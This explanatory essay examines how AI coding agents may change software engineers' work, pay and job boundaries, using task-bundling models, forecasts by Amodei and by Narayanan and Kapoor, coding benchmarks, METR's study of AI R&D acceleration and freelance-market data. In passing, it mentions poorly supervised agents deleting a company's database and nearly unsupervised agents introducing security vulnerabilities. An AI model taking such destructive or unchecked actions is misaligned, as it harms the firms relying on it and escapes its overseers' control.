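Garicano's two main examples are travel agents and accountants. Online booking separated searching and ticketing from the rest of the travel agent's job, and employment fell more than 60 percent from its dot-com-era peak. The remaining agents moved to planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Relative to that average, pay per worker rose about 14 percent, while the occupation's total pay fell by more than half. Average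 pay may have risen partly because the lowest-paid agents left.

Accountants did better. A 2013 study gave their occupation a 94 percent chance of automation, but the United States still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors. Official projections show their number growing 5 percent through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls 6 percent. Recording transactions is easy to separate from the rest of an accountant's work, which includes interpreting tax law for particular clients and taking legal responsibility for audits.

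### What it costs to split a job

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes the trade-off behind these boundaries. The most expert task in a job sets its pay, so it is expensive to have the expert do simpler work too. But anyone else who does that work has to reconstruct what the expert already knows.

Suppose a feature takes an engineer 4 hours of design and review and 6 hours of coding, at $100 an hour. A less experienced programmer could do the coding for $50 an hour, which would save $300. But each hour the engineer spends explaining the work to the programmer costs $150, because both are paid for that time, so two hours of explanation would cancel the saving. If a coding agent could do the same coding for $20, the saving would be $580, and each hour of explanation would cost only the engineer's $100. Handing off the coding would then save money if the explanation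 took less than 5.8 hours. Combining design and coding in one job therefore protects the engineer's coding work much less against an agent than against a cheaper colleague.

The main weakness in the idea that strong bundles protect workers is that AI can make tasks cheaper to separate as well as cheaper to do. Garicano accepts this danger, and *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of his July talk, describes unbundling as a greater threat to workers than automation. If coordination becomes cheap, AI does more of the tasks and leaves only "shells of jobs". More people can then do the remaining work, which drives down pay.

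In Gans's model, a strong bundle can also preserve the top job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. A senior engineer who uses an agent for work that once went to a junior colleague keeps a broad, well-paid job, but the firm no longer needs the colleague.

AI can also lead firms to combine tasks into broader jobs instead of splitting them up. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that chooses how to divide a sequence of tasks into jobs. When AI carries out several steps in a row, the worker needs only enough skill to check the final result, so one person can cover more of the sequence. This favours broader jobs, but easier hand-offs favour narrower ones, and the net effect depends on which change is larger. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) adds that AI can regroup tasks even when it doesn't fully automate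 any of them, because it changes how hard it is to pass information between tasks.

### How strong is the bundle in software?

Press coverage of the research by Garicano and colleagues has emphasised the danger to software jobs. Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, a digest of that coverage, describes IT as especially at risk. Garicano's own remarks are more mixed. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he called AI's coding work "really spectacular" but said that programmers' employment had not dropped much, apart from some decline among junior staff. In his essay, he discusses what engineers and others will do, and answers in part that he expects much of the employment that survives AI to be in strong bundles.

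All three of Garicano's forces apply to software engineering. A report of a small fault may reveal a problem with the whole design. An engineer who has written part of a payments system is usually better at reviewing changes to it. When an AI-written change causes an outage, a bank needs to know who approved it.

But tasks in software are also unusually easy to separate. A written ticket describes what to do, automated tests check much of the result, and a pull request presents the change in a standard form. Gans finds that automation splits a job when the machine has such standardised interfaces, but tends to widen it when the worker needs their own knowledge of the context to operate the machine. The port of Bun combined thorough tests with Sumner's own knowledge of the program, and it widened his job to cover a team's work.

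Software engineering therefore probably contains both kinds of bundle. A programmer who turns detailed tickets into code resembles the bookkeeping clerk, while an engineer who decides what a bank's system should do and answers for its failures is closer to the accountant. Gans expects job boundaries in software to move quickly as firms separate technical work from oversight and dealing with clients.

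Pay already differs along similar lines. Richardson and Wang (2026), in *Unbundling jobs*, found that in IT jobs, design and evaluation go with higher pay, while maintenance and monitoring go with lower pay. Employers also value some IT tasks less than they did before 2022. People who do design work tend to be more senior, so an engineer who gave up maintenance for design would not necessarily earn the difference. If firms do split the job, though, an engineer's pay will depend a good deal on which half they keep.

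## Which tasks still need an engineer, and for how long

Keeping the better-paid half of the job helps an engineer only until AI can do that half too, or until employers stop caring whether a person does it. The tasks usually expected to keep needing an engineer are deciding what to build, specifying it, checking it, understanding the system and answering for failures. A task can still need an engineer because AI does it badly or because people want a human to be responsible for it. The bank's card-freezing feature shows how these reasons differ.

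| Task | In the card example | Does AI do it badly? | Would people want a human even if AI did it well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | Choosing card freezing over a savings tool | Partly, because it often lacks facts about customers and the bank's priorities | Yes for large choices, but the human may be a manager |
| Specifying it | Settling that a freeze must not block a refund | Yes, where nobody has stated the requirement | Probably not |
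| Checking it | Confirming that frozen cards really stop working | Less so where good tests exist | Yes, where a rule or a client requires approval |
| Understanding the system | Knowing which old program also reads the card's status | Yes, where the knowledge isn't written down | Only so that someone can answer for the system |
| Answering for failures | Explaining to a regulator why a frozen card was charged | Skill isn't the obstacle, since AI can't be fined or fired | Yes |

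Some tasks need an engineer only because AI does them badly, and a better model can end that need. Where a person must be responsible for the work, the need lasts until laws, contracts or customs change, but it may protect few jobs. Suppose an engineer at a bank needs 20 hours a week to understand one payment system well enough to answer for it, so each engineer covers two systems. If AI explanations reduce that to 4 hours, each engineer can cover ten. The bank then needs a fifth as many engineers for the same systems, and would have to run five times as many systems to keep them all.

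### The decide-execute-deliver argument

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2026 that engineers will remain necessary. They compare software work to a sandwich with three layers: *deciding* (framing the problem, specifying requirements and planning), *executing* (designing and writing the code) and *delivering* (testing, verifying, integrating and maintaining it). Engineers switch back and forth between these layers during a project.

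They argue that the bottlenecks are deciding and specifying what to build, verifying the result and being accountable for it, and the deep understanding of the code, the business and its environment that both require. Writing code, the middle layer, was never the bottleneck, and AI has already compressed most of it, so even instant and perfect execution would change little from now on.

They cite a 2019 paper which reported that earlier studies had put coding at anywhere from 9 to 61 percent of developers' time. The same paper drew on data from about 6,000 developers at Microsoft who, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), spent about 15 percent of a typical day writing or reading code, 14 percent debugging, 8 percent running tests and 2 percent on documentation. If AI made only the coding instant, and developers spent the saved time on their other work, output would rise by 18 percent. If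 it made all four activities instant, output would rise by 64 percent. If coding took 61 percent of the time, the top of the earlier range, making it instant would raise output to 2.6 times its original level.

These figures show that coding took up a minority of the day at Microsoft, but not that AI can't help with the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this, so they derived the three bottlenecks from engineers' own accounts of what is hard to automate. Engineers know the work well, but they also have an incentive to think their judgement is hard to replace, and they were describing the models of the time.

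Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the GitHub data, which they summarise as eight times as much code but only 30 percent more releases. Those figures come from two different results. The data show eight times as much code and 20 percent more releases for supervised agents, and about seventeen times as much code and 30 percent more releases for all three kinds of tool. Either correct pair supports their point slightly better than the one they use. But the same data also suggest that agents have begun to help with the outer layers.

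Further evidence comes from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Only 44 percent of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' commits. Developers asked for help understanding existing code in 19 percent of requests and for new code in 13 percent. When developers let agents work almost unsupervised, the commits introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of commits written by people alone. The developers volunteered their sessions, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw strong conclusions from the data.

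### What the argument owes to Brooks

Narayanan and Kapoor credit Fred Brooks with the classic explanation of why deciding is hard to automate. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) separated the *essential* tasks of software from the *accidental* ones. The essential tasks are working out a program's complex conceptual structure, and the accidental ones are expressing that structure in a programming language within limits of memory and speed. He argued that no single development promised even a tenfold improvement in productivity within a decade.

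Eliminating accidental tasks would make engineers ten times as productive only if those tasks took up 90 percent of their time. If they took up half, productivity would double.

The port of Bun fits Brooks's distinction, even though output per engineer rose almost 70 times. The old program and its tests already specified what the new program had to do, so most of the remaining work was accidental in Brooks's sense.

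According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Brooks expected AI, like other technologies, to reduce only accidental complexity. That was reasonable in 1986, but a model that can propose a design or detect that two requirements conflict helps with the essential tasks, and the arithmetic sets no limit on how much. Brooks therefore gives a better explanation of why faster coding has limited benefits than of why engineers will always be needed for the essential tasks.

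### Whether better models can take over the outer layers

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the outer layers have resisted AI for reasons other than its limited capabilities. For deciding, they argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it, so making that decision well no longer gives a firm an advantage. People then move on to higher-level decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor see no ceiling to this process because software keeps becoming more complex.

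This argument works only if people remain better than AI at higher-level decisions, such as which products to build. If AI became better at those too, a firm would gain nothing by having a person make them. But AI may not be that capable for a long time.

Their argument about delivery has a similar weakness. They write that today's AI is so unreliable that releasing critical software without fully testing and understanding it would endanger the firm, but unreliability is also a limit on capability. They also claim that societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy, even after the technical barriers are gone. That claim doesn't depend on capability, and liability law and industry-specific rules already provide much of this accountability.

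Narayanan and Kapoor expect the engineer's role to resemble a crane operator's, with AI doing most of the work while a person keeps it under control. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since one crane operator can replace many people who carried loads by hand.

Firms can also choose less oversight, as the company that doubled its pull requests did. Narayanan and Kapoor think that cases of agents deleting a company's database make the news because such carelessness is unusual. But they call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps in our knowledge.

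Willison (2026) broadly agrees with their essay but finds that AI also helps him decide and verify. He thinks his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problems and the agents' solutions. If other engineers find the same, understanding will probably stay scarce longer than the other tasks.

### Amodei's centaur phase

Dario Amodei expects engineers to remain necessary for a much shorter time. In a February 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, he said that software was already in its "centaur phase". In chess, a centaur is a person and a program playing as a team. Amodei said that for 15 or 20 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a person checking a program's moves could beat any person or program playing alone. Eventually the program no longer benefited from the person's help.

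He expects software to follow the same course. Models first do part of an engineer's job, which makes the engineer more productive. Later they do everything that engineers used to do, and engineers manage them. He worries about the last phase, when the models can work without managers. He said demand for engineers may rise before then, but that period "may be very brief".

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from the same month, Patel asked Amodei how close AI was to doing the whole job. Amodei complained that people had confused several predictions: that AI will write 90 percent of the code, that it will write all of it, that it will do 90 percent of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setup and testing, and that it will do all of them. Even then, he said, engineers could move on to new, higher-level work. He sees a 90 percent fall in demand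 for engineers as a further step, but thinks it will happen too.

Amodei was confident that AI would be able to do end-to-end coding within one or two years. He had some doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. But he said models trained on verifiable tasks were already improving at other kinds.

Patel objected that Amodei's idea of the job might include writing long memos about a grand vision. Amodei replied that this was part of the company's job, not the software engineer's, though he accepted that engineers write design documents. Narayanan and Kapoor count much more of deciding what to build as engineering. If firms keep people to make those decisions but call them product managers, Amodei could be right about the number of engineers while Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the work still needs people.

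His remarks in May about the last 10 percent of a job are compatible with this forecast, though they sound more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei also mentioned Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. This limit protects people only while AI can't do the last part. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause large disruption.

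Amodei's company sells coding agents, and customers may buy more of them if they expect AI to replace engineers. But he also sees unreleased models before outsiders do, so his forecasts deserve some weight.

### How well chess fits software

The rules of chess define exactly who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Most software projects have no exact definition of success until someone supplies one, and the bank's customers, managers and regulators may want different things from the same app. The comparison with chess fits best where tests define the right result, as they did for Bun.

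In the same interview, Amodei said that chess and Go also differ from the real world in having an extremely high ceiling on how much intelligence helps. The real world has many "limiters", he said, such as the need to try things out and comply with laws. He was talking about biology, but a bank also has to run pilots and satisfy regulators. A slightly better design for a card-freezing feature may make no difference to anyone, even though a similar improvement at chess would win more games. This doesn't clearly favour engineers, because if a good design is enough, AI doesn't have to be better than the best engineer to replace one.

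The chess precedent also doesn't support calling the centaur phase in software "brief". Amodei says the phase lasted 15 or 20 years in chess, about half a career. He expects a shorter one in software because he thinks AI is now improving and spreading much faster and will cause disruption within a few years.

People still earn money from chess because audiences enjoy watching people compete, but hardly anyone would pay to watch an engineer write a payments system. However, someone has to answer to a regulator when a payments system fails, and that responsibility could preserve a human role in software that never existed in chess.

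Chess does suggest a good test of whether the centaur phase has ended. A firm could give the same tasks to agents working alone and to agents supervised by engineers, then ask independent judges which results are better. If the supervised results were no better, supervision would be adding cost without improving the software. Most benchmarks test agents alone, so they can't show whether supervision helps.

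### Code that a maintainer would accept

Some recent benchmarks test whether AI can specify and check its own work well enough. In June 2026, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presented a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would merge an AI's changes. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the agent gets a real project and one reported issue, then works without help. Its mark depends on hidden tests and the maintainer's own criteria, which cover whether the change works, breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions.

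Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, whose solutions change 89 percent more lines on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent and Grok 4.7 28.6 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores give a solution zero if it fails a criterion that would block merging, and otherwise a weighted mark on all the criteria. The average score is therefore not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. If 60 of 100 solutions pass the blocking criteria and those 60 average 80 percent of the marks, the score is 48 percent rather than 60 percent.

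Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, writes that models struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. This supports the view that specification and understanding are still scarce. But the larger tasks in the new version of the benchmark also widened Opus 5.5's lead over Grok 4.7 from 7 percentage points to 17. If some models handle large tasks much better than others, later models will probably do better still. The benchmark also does not test whether models can decide what to build, because someone has already chosen the issue.

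Older results suggest something similar. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

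Agents did worse on private company code in a small test from September. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used ten tasks from companies' own programs, such as calculating taxes or moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, resolving 38.8 percent. The tasks depend on each company's own rules and ways of writing code, so they are a reasonable test of whether an agent understands a particular system. But with only ten tasks, success or failure on one can move the result by 10 points.

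Low benchmark scores may not last. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce about 20 percent of the research results in the CORE-Bench benchmark, and fifteen months later they had practically solved it, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

### AI code review

AI can review code much more reliably when someone has written down what to look for. In FrontierCode, once a maintainer has spent 40 hours defining a good solution, the tests and criteria can grade any number of attempts. At a salary of $150,000, those 40 hours cost about $2,900, far too much for a routine change. A reviewer who knows the project can often judge such a change without written criteria, so some of the work of reviewing is deciding what a good solution is. An AI reviewer would have to infer the criteria, and Cognition finds that models are still weak at this.

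Sumner reported 19 faults after the port of Bun, or about one per 28,000 lines. That is a very good result for AI review combined with thorough tests, but it doesn't show how well the reviewing agents would have done without the tests.

Evidence from ordinary work is weaker. At the company that doubled its pull requests, reverts did not rise while AI did much more of the reviewing, but people also still reviewed most of the changes.

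### Faster research at Anthropic

AI research is a harder test of the outer layers because so much of the work is deciding what to do. Anthropic divides building a model into engineering (including writing code and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and working out what to try next). If AI can speed up the whole process, it may be helping to make research decisions as well as to write code.

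METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

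The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

A doubling is compatible with both sides of the argument. If AI accounts for 80 percent of it, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Instant execution could have that effect if execution had taken up at least 44 percent of researchers' time, which is plausible. The required share rises with the size of the gain:

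| Speed of progress due to AI | Least share of the work that execution must have taken |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 44% |
| 3 times | 67% |
| 5 times | 80% |

The calculation assumes that progress is proportional to the work researchers get done. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers' output probably has to rise by more than the pace of progress does, which would make the true shares higher. If progress were five times as fast as before, it would be hard to argue that AI was speeding up only execution.

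That may happen soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and expects its model Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Todd's forecast assumes that AI will take over the harder parts of research as steadily as it took over the easier ones, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

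A reader commenting on Kwa's calculation about Anthropic's code wrote that AI let their team test product ideas faster and more cheaply, but that the team found good ones about as often as before. This is only one anonymous account, but it shows how deciding what to build could still limit progress even when testing an idea costs very little.

It is also unclear how far METR's finding applies to work without clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models' capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

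### Comparative advantage

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith argues that people would keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at everything. His argument is based on *comparative advantage*. A person or machine has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

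Smith applies this to AI and doctors. Suppose one unit of computing power can provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, while a human doctor provides $200 worth. If the same unit could earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering, using it for medicine would forgo $1,000. So AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, even though AI is five times as good at medicine.

This holds only while computing power is scarce. In Smith's example, a fifth of a unit of computing power can replace an hour of the doctor's work, so the doctor can't charge more for an hour than that fifth costs. The table shows how the limit on pay changes with the price of computing.

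| What a unit of computing could earn elsewhere | Cost of replacing an hour of the doctor's work | Most the doctor can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $2 | $2 |

The doctor has a comparative advantage in the first row, and people would still have one in some task in the last row, but that task might pay almost nothing. Comparative advantage determines who does which task, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay is enough to live on.

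Smith replies that comparative advantage will still matter even if computing is cheap. As AI produces more, he argues, society gets richer and demands more from AI, so computing power always has a valuable alternative use. But the price of computing depends on the least valuable use that people still buy it for, not the most valuable one. If firms build data centres faster than they find new uses worth $2,000, the price falls. Whether they will is an empirical question, as is whether demand for software will keep up with output per engineer.

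Smith accepts that good pay isn't guaranteed. Horses also had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars and trucks made better use of the land and human effort that horses needed. AI could similarly price people out of energy, and he favours some limits on data centres to prevent this. He also thinks the rising cost of chip factories may keep computing scarce without government intervention.

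Even in Smith's optimistic example, AI takes over the engineering and people do something else. Comparative advantage would likewise move people out of software engineering if writing software is among the most valuable uses of computing power.

The port of Bun gives a rough limit on what employers would now pay engineers to translate a well-tested program by hand. AI usage for the port cost about $165,000 and replaced roughly three years of engineers' work, or about $55,000 per year of work. An employer with a similar program would have little reason to pay an engineer $150,000 a year to translate it. If AI prices halved, the limit would fall to about $27,500. This limit doesn't apply to the work of people like Sumner, who ran the port, because the agents couldn't yet replace them.

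### What would count against each side

A rise in hiring over the next year or two wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Amodei also thinks demand may rise during the centaur phase. What happens once AI can do the disputed tasks would be better evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about delivery if banks and hospitals routinely released AI-written changes that no engineer understood, without more outages or higher insurance costs. A fivefold rise in finished software per engineer at ordinary firms would also count against them. Even if coding had taken 61 percent of engineers' time, making it instant would raise output only 2.6 times, so the rest of the rise would have to come from AI doing much of the deciding and delivering.

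Amodei forecast that AI would handle coding end to end within one or two years, which we can check by February 2028. If it does, and five years later firms still employ about as many engineers to do work that agents can't do as well alone, the centaur phase will not have been brief. He gave no date for the 90 percent fall in demand, so that prediction is much harder to test.

The price of computing is the main evidence to watch when judging the comparative advantage argument. Smith's optimism would look more justified if growing demand for AI raised the price of the AI usage needed to replace an hour of an engineer's work. If that price fell very low and pay for the same work fell with it, his critics would be right about pay, even if everyone still had a job. If the price fell very low but engineers' pay held up, employers would most likely be paying for understanding or responsibility that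 AI didn't provide.

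## Who else can do the work, and who keeps the gain

An engineer's pay depends on what the employer would have to pay the next person who could do the same job. Important work that needs a human can still pay badly because many people can do it. Driving a school bus is a responsible job, but far more people can learn to do it than can learn to fly an airliner, and it pays far less.

The earlier formula for pay assumed that nobody could enter the profession. If AI multiplies output per engineer by *A* and the number of people doing the work by *N*, pay changes by a factor of

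*A*^((ε − 1)/ε) × *N*^(−1/ε)

With a fivefold gain in output per engineer and a demand elasticity of 1.5, pay rises by 71 percent if nobody enters the field, rises by 8 percent if the number of engineers doubles, and falls by 18 percent if it triples. The calculation assumes that newcomers are as productive as existing engineers, so it probably overstates how much they lower pay. But if enough people enter, engineers' pay can fall even when demand is elastic.

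### Easy tasks, hard tasks and entry

Automation sometimes keeps newcomers out of an occupation and sometimes lets them in. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain the difference by ranking tasks by the expertise they require. A worker can do any task up to their own level but none above it, and must do every task in the job that machines don't. Newcomers can therefore enter only if they can do the hardest remaining task.

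Suppose 1,000 people have expertise spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a job consists of tasks at levels 20, 50 and 80. Only the 200 people above 80 can do all three. If a machine takes over the hardest task, the required level drops to 50 and 500 people qualify. The 300 newcomers may get a better job than they had, while the original 200 face more competition.

If the machine takes over the two easier tasks instead, the same 200 people qualify, but they can spend the whole day on work that few others can do. The pool may even shrink, because someone who could do the hard task for an hour a day may not manage it for eight. Autor and Thompson therefore expect automation of easy tasks to raise pay and lower employment, and automation of hard tasks to do the reverse. In their formal model, automation always raises total output but never benefits everyone.

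Their main example compares bookkeeping clerks with inventory clerks, who both lost routine work to computers. Bookkeeping clerks lost simple recording tasks and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the tasks that took training, such as computing prices, and were left with counting and stocking.

| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| US employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
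| US employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Bookkeeping clerks' hourly pay rose by 39 percent while their number fell by almost a third. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their number nearly tripled. If hours per worker didn't change, total pay fell by about 5 percent for bookkeeping clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks, even though each inventory clerk earned less.

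Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of two that could differ for many reasons. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, and measured expertise by how far each description relied on rare, specialised words. This measure is crude, but it predicts pay. They also acknowledge that bookkeeping jobs may instead have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1. As with travel agents, some of the rise in average pay may have come from the lowest-paid workers leaving.

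Taxi driving is a more familiar case of a job losing its hard task to automation. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says drivers' knowledge of local streets used to set them apart. Satellite navigation automated that knowledge, so wages fell and many more people became drivers.

### Was coding the hard part of the job?

Whether engineers will resemble bookkeeping clerks or taxi drivers depends on which part of their job was the hard one. For a long time that seemed to be coding, which took years to learn. A hospital manager who knew exactly how a booking system should work still had to hire someone to write it. Most countries don't license software engineers as they do doctors, so little else keeps people out. If AI removes the need to write code, the manager can build the system, and engineers lose their protection from competition.

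The opposite case is that coding was the easy part, at least for experienced engineers, and judgement was always scarcer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue something close to this. On this view, AI frees engineers for harder work, and newcomers who can't do that work are no threat to them.

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, think both cases are right, for different people. Basic coding is a supporting task for a senior engineer but the main expert task of a junior one, so they expect senior pay to rise and entry-level pay to fall. They think entry-level employment might still grow as people enter the field who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

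The second forecast seems to conflict with Raymond and Dillon's finding that firms hired fewer junior engineers after adopting GitHub Copilot. The newcomers may be working under other job titles, such as analyst or product manager, so nobody counts them as engineers. Or firms may be giving the junior work to agents instead of hiring people for it.

Fewer junior jobs would eventually affect senior pay too. Autor and Thompson point out that firms can't all hire only people who gained their experience elsewhere. If nobody trains juniors, senior engineers will become scarcer over the next decade, which would raise their pay unless AI can do their work by then. Autor and Thompson expect other kinds of training to fill the gap, such as apprenticeships or programs like medical residencies.

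Even if judgement is the scarce skill, engineers may not be the people who have it. An accountant knows which rules a reconciliation program has to enforce, while an engineer usually has to ask. If the hardest remaining task requires knowledge of the customer's field, the accountant may be better placed to do it.

### Non-engineers who build software

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this. It covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The paper used an AI model to infer from each session the user's occupation, their expertise in the task, and whether the session succeeded. The strictest measure of success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests.

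In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs met this standard 34 percent of the time and people in other occupations 29 percent. Managers did slightly better than the software workers, though perhaps only because they are more likely to say when they got what they asked for. Expertise in the task mattered more than occupation. Novices succeeded in 15 percent of all sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher succeeded in 28 to 33 percent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

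This evidence suggests that AI has opened software development mainly to people who understand the problem well. The small gap between intermediate and expert users is less encouraging for top engineers, because it suggests that competent users can get most of the benefit without being experts.

The comparison between occupations has a serious weakness, though, because people choose their own tasks. A lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses in contracts may be attempting something much easier than an engineer who changes a payments system, so similar success rates don't show that the lawyer could do the engineer's job. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

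Other data show that many non-engineers are at least trying to do engineering work. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the number of non-developers among individual users of its agent Codex grew 137-fold between August 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI doesn't give the starting number, which may have been tiny, and Codex now does many things besides coding. More tellingly, over a quarter of the work that OpenAI's own business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Because they work at an AI company, they probably do much more of this than office workers elsewhere.

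This is part of a wider pattern of people using AI for work outside their own occupation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found that, excluding generic tasks such as writing emails, 43.5 percent of US users' work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks that belong to an occupation other than the user's own. The same tools that let other people do some engineering work also let engineers do some of the work of designers and analysts.

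Non-engineers lower engineers' pay only if they build things that someone would otherwise have hired an engineer to build. A finance worker's script for matching invoices may only replace an hour of copying between spreadsheets. Non-engineers may also be unable to tell whether their software is safe to rely on. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who make software by describing it to an AI, including professionals, novices and people who can't code. It concludes that the practice gives more people access to making software without spreading the expertise to evaluate it. That may not bother a shop owner who wants a stock list, but a bank can't accept it for a payments system. Competition from non-engineers should therefore be strongest for small programs whose failure would do little harm.

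### What clients pay for in freelance markets

Any effect of easier entry should appear early on freelance platforms, where clients can compare thousands of workers who all have access to the same AI tools. In *AI Turns Competence into a Commodity*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen concludes from 2.26 million freelance contracts that clients now care less about skill and more about price.

The contracts come from *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), which reaches a more cautious conclusion. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they predicted how many contracts a freelancer would win, using four things a client can see: the freelancer's credentials, hourly rate, reputation on the platform and description of their work. They then compared occupations that are more and less exposed to AI,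 before and after the release of ChatGPT.

Contracts in the most exposed occupations fell by about 7 percent relative to unexposed ones. The contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation to predicted demand fell by 7.8 percent, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. The rise is stronger evidence than the fall. As Siddiq and Zhang point out, the contributions add up to predicted demand by construction, so some of them had to fall when demand fell.

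They also ran two more direct tests. Freelancers with strong profiles win more contracts than those with weak ones, and this gap narrowed by an extra 6.2 percent in the most exposed occupations, and by 10.3 percent in the last four quarters. Demand also shifted from expensive freelancers to cheap ones, by 3.2 percent over the whole period, which could easily be chance, but by 7.9 percent in the last four quarters, which is statistically significant.

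If a strong profile used to bring in twice as many contracts as a weak one, it would bring in about 1.8 times as many after a 10.3 percent narrowing. So Nielsen goes too far in writing that buyers have stopped caring even about proof of skill. The study also measured contracts won rather than pay. It used profiles and hourly rates from March 2026 and missed anyone who had closed their account by then.

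For engineers, the main limitation is that the results cover all kinds of freelance work. The most exposed occupation is translation, and there is no separate estimate for software. Studies that look at programming give a mixed picture:

- *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that after ChatGPT appeared, the supply of freelancers shrank much less in programming than in other fields, while demand changed by about the same amount. It concludes that people from other fields were moving into programming. The data are early, but this is the kind of entry that would push pay down.
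- *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports a finding by Teutloff and colleagues that points to a split. In work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.
- *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, found that web development lost 2 percentage points of its share of Upwork job posts between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, more than any other category. Mobile development gained 2.3 points, more than any other.

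The last study also found that posts asking for AI skills or tools had fixed-price budgets about 52 percent higher than other posts in the same category and month. Some of the difference may reflect larger projects, but these posts also offered higher hourly rates. Skill with AI therefore still seems scarce enough to earn a premium, at least in what clients say they will pay.

### Why pay can fall behind productivity

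An engineer who finishes twice as much work with AI will not usually earn twice as much, because a salary depends mostly on what employers have to offer to attract someone with similar skills. Programming has paid well for decades partly because it was hard to learn, automate or outsource, and AI makes all three easier. If AI tools let more people write more code, the supply of programming grows, and pay can stagnate or fall even though each engineer produces more.

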